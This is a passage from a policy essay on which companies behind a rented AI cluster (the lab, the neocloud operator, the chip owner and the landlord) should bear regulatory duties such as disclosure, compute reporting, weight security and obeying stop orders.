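This approach works well for labs that rent, because a lab's spending counts wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. At $3 per GPU-hour, the example cluster would cost the lab about $1.3 billion a year, so the lease could show that the lab planned to pass the limit. But only spending on research and development counts. If half the GPUs served customers, only about $660 million of the rent would count, and a lab with few other costs might avoid the law. The lab and the regulator could argue over how to divide the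 rent between research and serving customers, much as they might argue over which operations count toward a training run.

Legislators could also count spending on computing power alone, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an alternative. A carelessly drafted rule of this kind would cover the special-purpose company because it spends about $4 billion on equipment, even though it develops nothing.

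*Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, is more favorable to computing thresholds. It describes computing use as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, and as directly linked to hardware. That link is useful in a rented cluster, because a regulator can compare the lab's report with the neocloud's bills. The bills could also help the regulator verify spending, so legislators could choose a spending limit without losing this check.

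A lab might try to stay under a spending limit by spreading its costs over several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that corporate, bankruptcy, labor and banking law already have ways to treat related companies as one. Such a scheme would also be easy to spot because there are so few frontier developers.

Another proposal would put developers under an industry body with legal powers. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the executive branch is considering one. In the version it describes, the body's rules would legally bind all frontier developers, who could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. The body could set security standards for rented clusters, but a neocloud that wasn't a member would have to follow them only if its contract with the lab required it.

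The main weakness of binding only the lab is that the regulator would have to rely on what the lab reports. Heim and colleagues warn that such reports may not be reliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. A spending threshold would also miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for risks from systems behind the frontier.

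### The case for the operator

A company that rents out computing power deals with all its customers, including any the government has never heard of. Egan and Heim add that it can suspend a customer at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after export. Heim and colleagues compare providers to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities, keep records and sometimes refuse boarding. They want providers to help secure models, keep records of computing use, check what customers report and cut off those who break the rules. These duties would supplement the rules for developers.

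Under Egan and Heim's scheme, the provider would verify a customer's directors and beneficial owners, ask the general purpose of the work and, where relevant, investigate anyone to whom the customer sublets. It would then watch for use that didn't match the stated purpose. The government would define high-risk profiles, which might include unclear funding or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need, and the provider would report customers who matched them.

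They suggested starting with customers who used as much computing power as it took to train models like GPT-4. In 2023, only a handful of models had required that much. The example cluster could reach GPT-4's estimated total, about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, in less than a week.

Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low, partly because the affected providers were large companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and Nvidia. Neoclouds have since become major suppliers, and many have less money and fewer compliance staff than those companies. They may have to get some of the information from a landlord or a chip owner. Contracts like CoreWeave's with OpenAI now restrict the monitoring that the scheme would need.

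The law has also changed. President Trump revoked the executive order that Heim and colleagues used as their main example, and the newer state laws bind developers. Egan and Heim also wanted to close the gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. The Commerce Department acted on this in November 2026. In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) called the action the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The gap in checks on foreign customers is therefore smaller than it was in 2023, but checks on American customers remain largely voluntary.

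These changes weaken the case for making a neocloud judge whether its customer's work is dangerous, but do little to weaken the case for making it keep records or carry out an official order, because it already has the billing data and the controls.

Heim and colleagues acknowledge that some customers might move their work elsewhere if only one country imposed such duties. A lab with a five-year lease on 50,000 GPUs could not move all its work quickly, but it could choose another country for its next cluster.

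### The case for the chip owner

Chips are easier to count than models or contracts. Few companies design the most advanced ones, and inspectors can check serial numbers against purchase records. A registry like the one Chaudhry proposed could help a regulator find a large cluster without reading any of the lab's data. If the government can seize unregistered chips, owners also have a lot to lose, so lenders would insist on good records before financing chip purchases.

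The Chip Security Act would create something close to a registry for exported chips. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) says it would require companies to track advanced AI processors to prevent smuggling. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July 2026 on a move to add three export control measures to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell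 Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

The clearest guide to how the act would work is a June version by a Michigan congressman, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, though the final wording may differ. It would give Commerce a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be part of the chip. Commerce could accept:

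- periodic audits or inventories at the site;
- periodic statements from a trusted company that it can account for all the chips;
- location checks by "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply;
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

A ping puts an upper limit on distance because signals cannot travel faster than light. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometers away. A server in Kuala Lumpur that received this reply could rule out Beijing but not Singapore. The reply does not show which company is using the chip.

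Huizenga's text doesn't settle which companies must comply, but requires Commerce to seek comments on which "categories of persons" the requirement should cover. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, and demand information for it from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer.

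If the example cluster were in Malaysia, that list would include Nvidia because it designed the chips, the landlord because its guards protect them, and probably the neocloud because it oversees them. The special-purpose company is harder to place because the list doesn't include ownership. The lab might not appear in the record, since export regulations would probably treat the neocloud as the end user.

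The option of periodic statements also favors binding the operator. An American company, or its subsidiary, could confirm that all the chips were accounted for if it continuously controlled, operated, repaired and disposed of them. An American neocloud could meet that condition, but a special-purpose company without engineers could not.

Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the record is optional. Rehman also wants random inspections, since an owner with advance warning could move chips before the auditors arrive. That concern is sound for a few hundred smuggled chips, but less so for a cluster of 50,000.

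It is also unclear how hard the tracking would be. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this.

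*Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reports measures that Nvidia announced on November 30. Faisal writes that neocloud customers outside the United States will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. If any of the software runs in the server's operating system, a neocloud that rents out bare metal will need the lab's cooperation to keep it running.

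Huizenga's text does not direct Commerce to cover chips in the United States or to require a kill switch, so it would be of little use for regulating an American cluster or enforcing an order to stop. Ownership records can help a regulator check other companies' reports, but ownership is a weak basis for most duties because investors can sell the chips without moving the servers.

### What changes when the only tenant is a famous lab?

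Identity checks add little when the neocloud already knows its only customer well. Comparing the lab's work with its stated purpose wouldn't help much either, because "training and running AI models" covers almost anything the lab might do.

The neocloud also has a strong reason not to report its customer, because losing the lab could put it out of business. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cluster earns about $150,000 an hour, so the neocloud could pay a $1 million fine with less than seven hours' rent.

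Banking shows how much enforcement can matter. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. A neocloud would probably need the threat of a larger penalty, because losing one suspicious customer would hurt it more than it would hurt a bank with thousands of others.

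Routine reports would reduce the conflict. If every neocloud had to report the GPU-hours of every large customer each quarter, it could file a report without accusing anyone. The law should also protect neoclouds from breach-of-contract claims for filing. Reports triggered by suspicion would still be useful, but they should not be a regulator's main source of information.

Egan and Heim also want providers to share information, so that a customer cannot avoid attention by splitting a project among several providers. They note that American antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. Sending the reports to a regulator, which could add them up, would avoid much of this problem.

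Heim and colleagues would apply their scheme to providers inside an AI company or closely linked to one, so that a lab couldn't avoid it by calling its use internal. If the lab bought the neocloud, the same corporate group would be responsible for both the report and the check on it. The landlord's electricity meter would be a more independent check on a claim that the cluster had been idle.

Since the special-purpose company has no staff, a legislature could require it to name an agent with engineers and enough money to pay a fine. In the example, that agent would almost certainly be the neocloud, so binding the neocloud directly would be simpler.

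### Three ways to divide the duties

The law could make one company responsible for a duty and require the others to help, so the regulator would know whom to contact. Singapore's rules for critical computer systems make the user responsible but leave the user to secure help by contract. A law for AI clusters could instead require the neocloud to give specified records to the lab or the regulator, whatever their contract said. This design fails if the regulator can't enforce the law against the responsible company, so the law would need to name a substitute. For a foreign lab with no local office, that could be the neocloud.

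Joint liability would let the regulator collect the whole fine from any of the companies, which could then sue each other for their shares. A company would gain little by moving its role to an empty subsidiary, because the other companies would still be liable. But a landlord that might have to pay the fine for an unreported training run would want to see the lab's job records. More outsiders would have access to sensitive information, and lenders would charge more to finance a risk they couldn't control. Joint liability is easier to justify when related companies have split up a business to avoid a duty.

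The law could divide duties by layer, making the landlord responsible for the building, the neocloud for the servers and the lab for its models. This arrangement comes closest to matching each company's duties to what it knows and can do. NERC's grid standards divide work between an owner and an operator, though both categories concern the site. The weakness of dividing duties by layer is that responsibility may be unclear where the layers meet. If the lab took over the servers' management controllers, for example, the law would have to make clear that responsibility for them had moved too. The regulator would also need a common identification number for the cluster to match the companies' reports to one another.

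### Five duties at the example cluster

The last column gives the closest published position. All other assessments in the table are the author's own.

| Duty | One company answers, others help | Joint liability | Separate duties by layer | Author's choice | Closest published position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose that the cluster exists | Good | Poor: duplicate reports | Fair: regulator must match the reports | Neocloud, with help from landlord and chip owner | The 2024 US cluster proposal, which could have covered both chip owner and neocloud |
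| Identify the user | Good | Poor: landlord may not know the lab | Fair: each company may know only its own customer | Neocloud, with lab and resellers naming further users | Egan and Heim |
| Report a large training run | Good | Poor: most companies cannot see it | Fair: no host sees the total | Lab, with usage records from every neocloud | Ball and Ramakrishnan for the lab; Heim and colleagues for the records |
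| Protect the weights | Fair: much depends on contracts | Fair: strong incentive, but hard to assign blame | Good | Each company for its own layer, with the lab coordinating | Heim and colleagues, for providers |
| Obey an order to stop | Fair: regulator may depend on the lab | Poor: companies may act too soon | Good, if the order of action is clear | Lab first, then neocloud, then landlord | Heim and colleagues, for providers |

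The neocloud should file a single report disclosing the cluster, because it knows how many chips it has installed, how they are connected and where they are. The special-purpose company can support the report with serial numbers, and the landlord can support it with the site's power capacity. The landlord could also give an earlier warning, because it usually applies for a grid connection long before the chips arrive.

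The neocloud should tell the regulator which lab is using the cluster and update the record when the lab's ownership changes. If a hyperscaler rents the cluster and supplies it to the lab, the hyperscaler should have to name the lab to both the neocloud and the regulator. The lab should report a sublease before the new user logs in, because others might not notice it.

The lab should report a training run, because it is the only company that sees the whole run. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a large developer might report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, with extra reports before major decisions. The lab would then have less need to decide whether a new round of training had produced a "new" model.

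A regulator could check the lab's reports against the neoclouds' records. Suppose a lab uses the example cluster for 21 days and two other neoclouds' clusters of the same size for six and five days. If the GPUs ran at 34% of peak speed, the three neoclouds would report about 11.9 × 10²⁵ operations in total. If the lab reported a training run of 10.8 × 10²⁵, safety tests might explain the difference. If it reported only 6.7 × 10²⁵, the regulator should ask about the rest. The check would be weaker over longer periods, because the lab would also use many of the GPUs to serve customers.

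**Protecting the weights.** A contract lets the lab sue a neocloud for poor security, but it doesn't let a regulator inspect the neocloud before a theft. The law should therefore make the landlord and the neocloud directly responsible for securing the doors, firmware and network equipment they control. The lab should keep the encryption keys and make sure the protections work together. The special-purpose company needs only a narrow duty. If it or its lenders repossess the equipment, they should have every disk securely erased before reselling it.

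The lab should be the first to act on an order to stop a model, because it can do so with the least damage and can also stop copies on other companies' servers. If the lab misses a short deadline, the neocloud should cut off the servers named in the order. The landlord should cut the power only if both fail and the danger justifies stopping everything in the hall.

The statute must give the regulator authority over the neocloud as well as the lab, so that a contract like CoreWeave's with OpenAI doesn't prevent the regulator from acting. It should also specify who pays for lost time, since each day of a full stop would cost about $3.6 million in rent at $3 per GPU-hour. If the lab could stop paying once the servers were shut off, the neocloud would have a reason to delay the shutdown. If the lab had to keep paying, it would bear the cost even if the regulator later withdrew the order.
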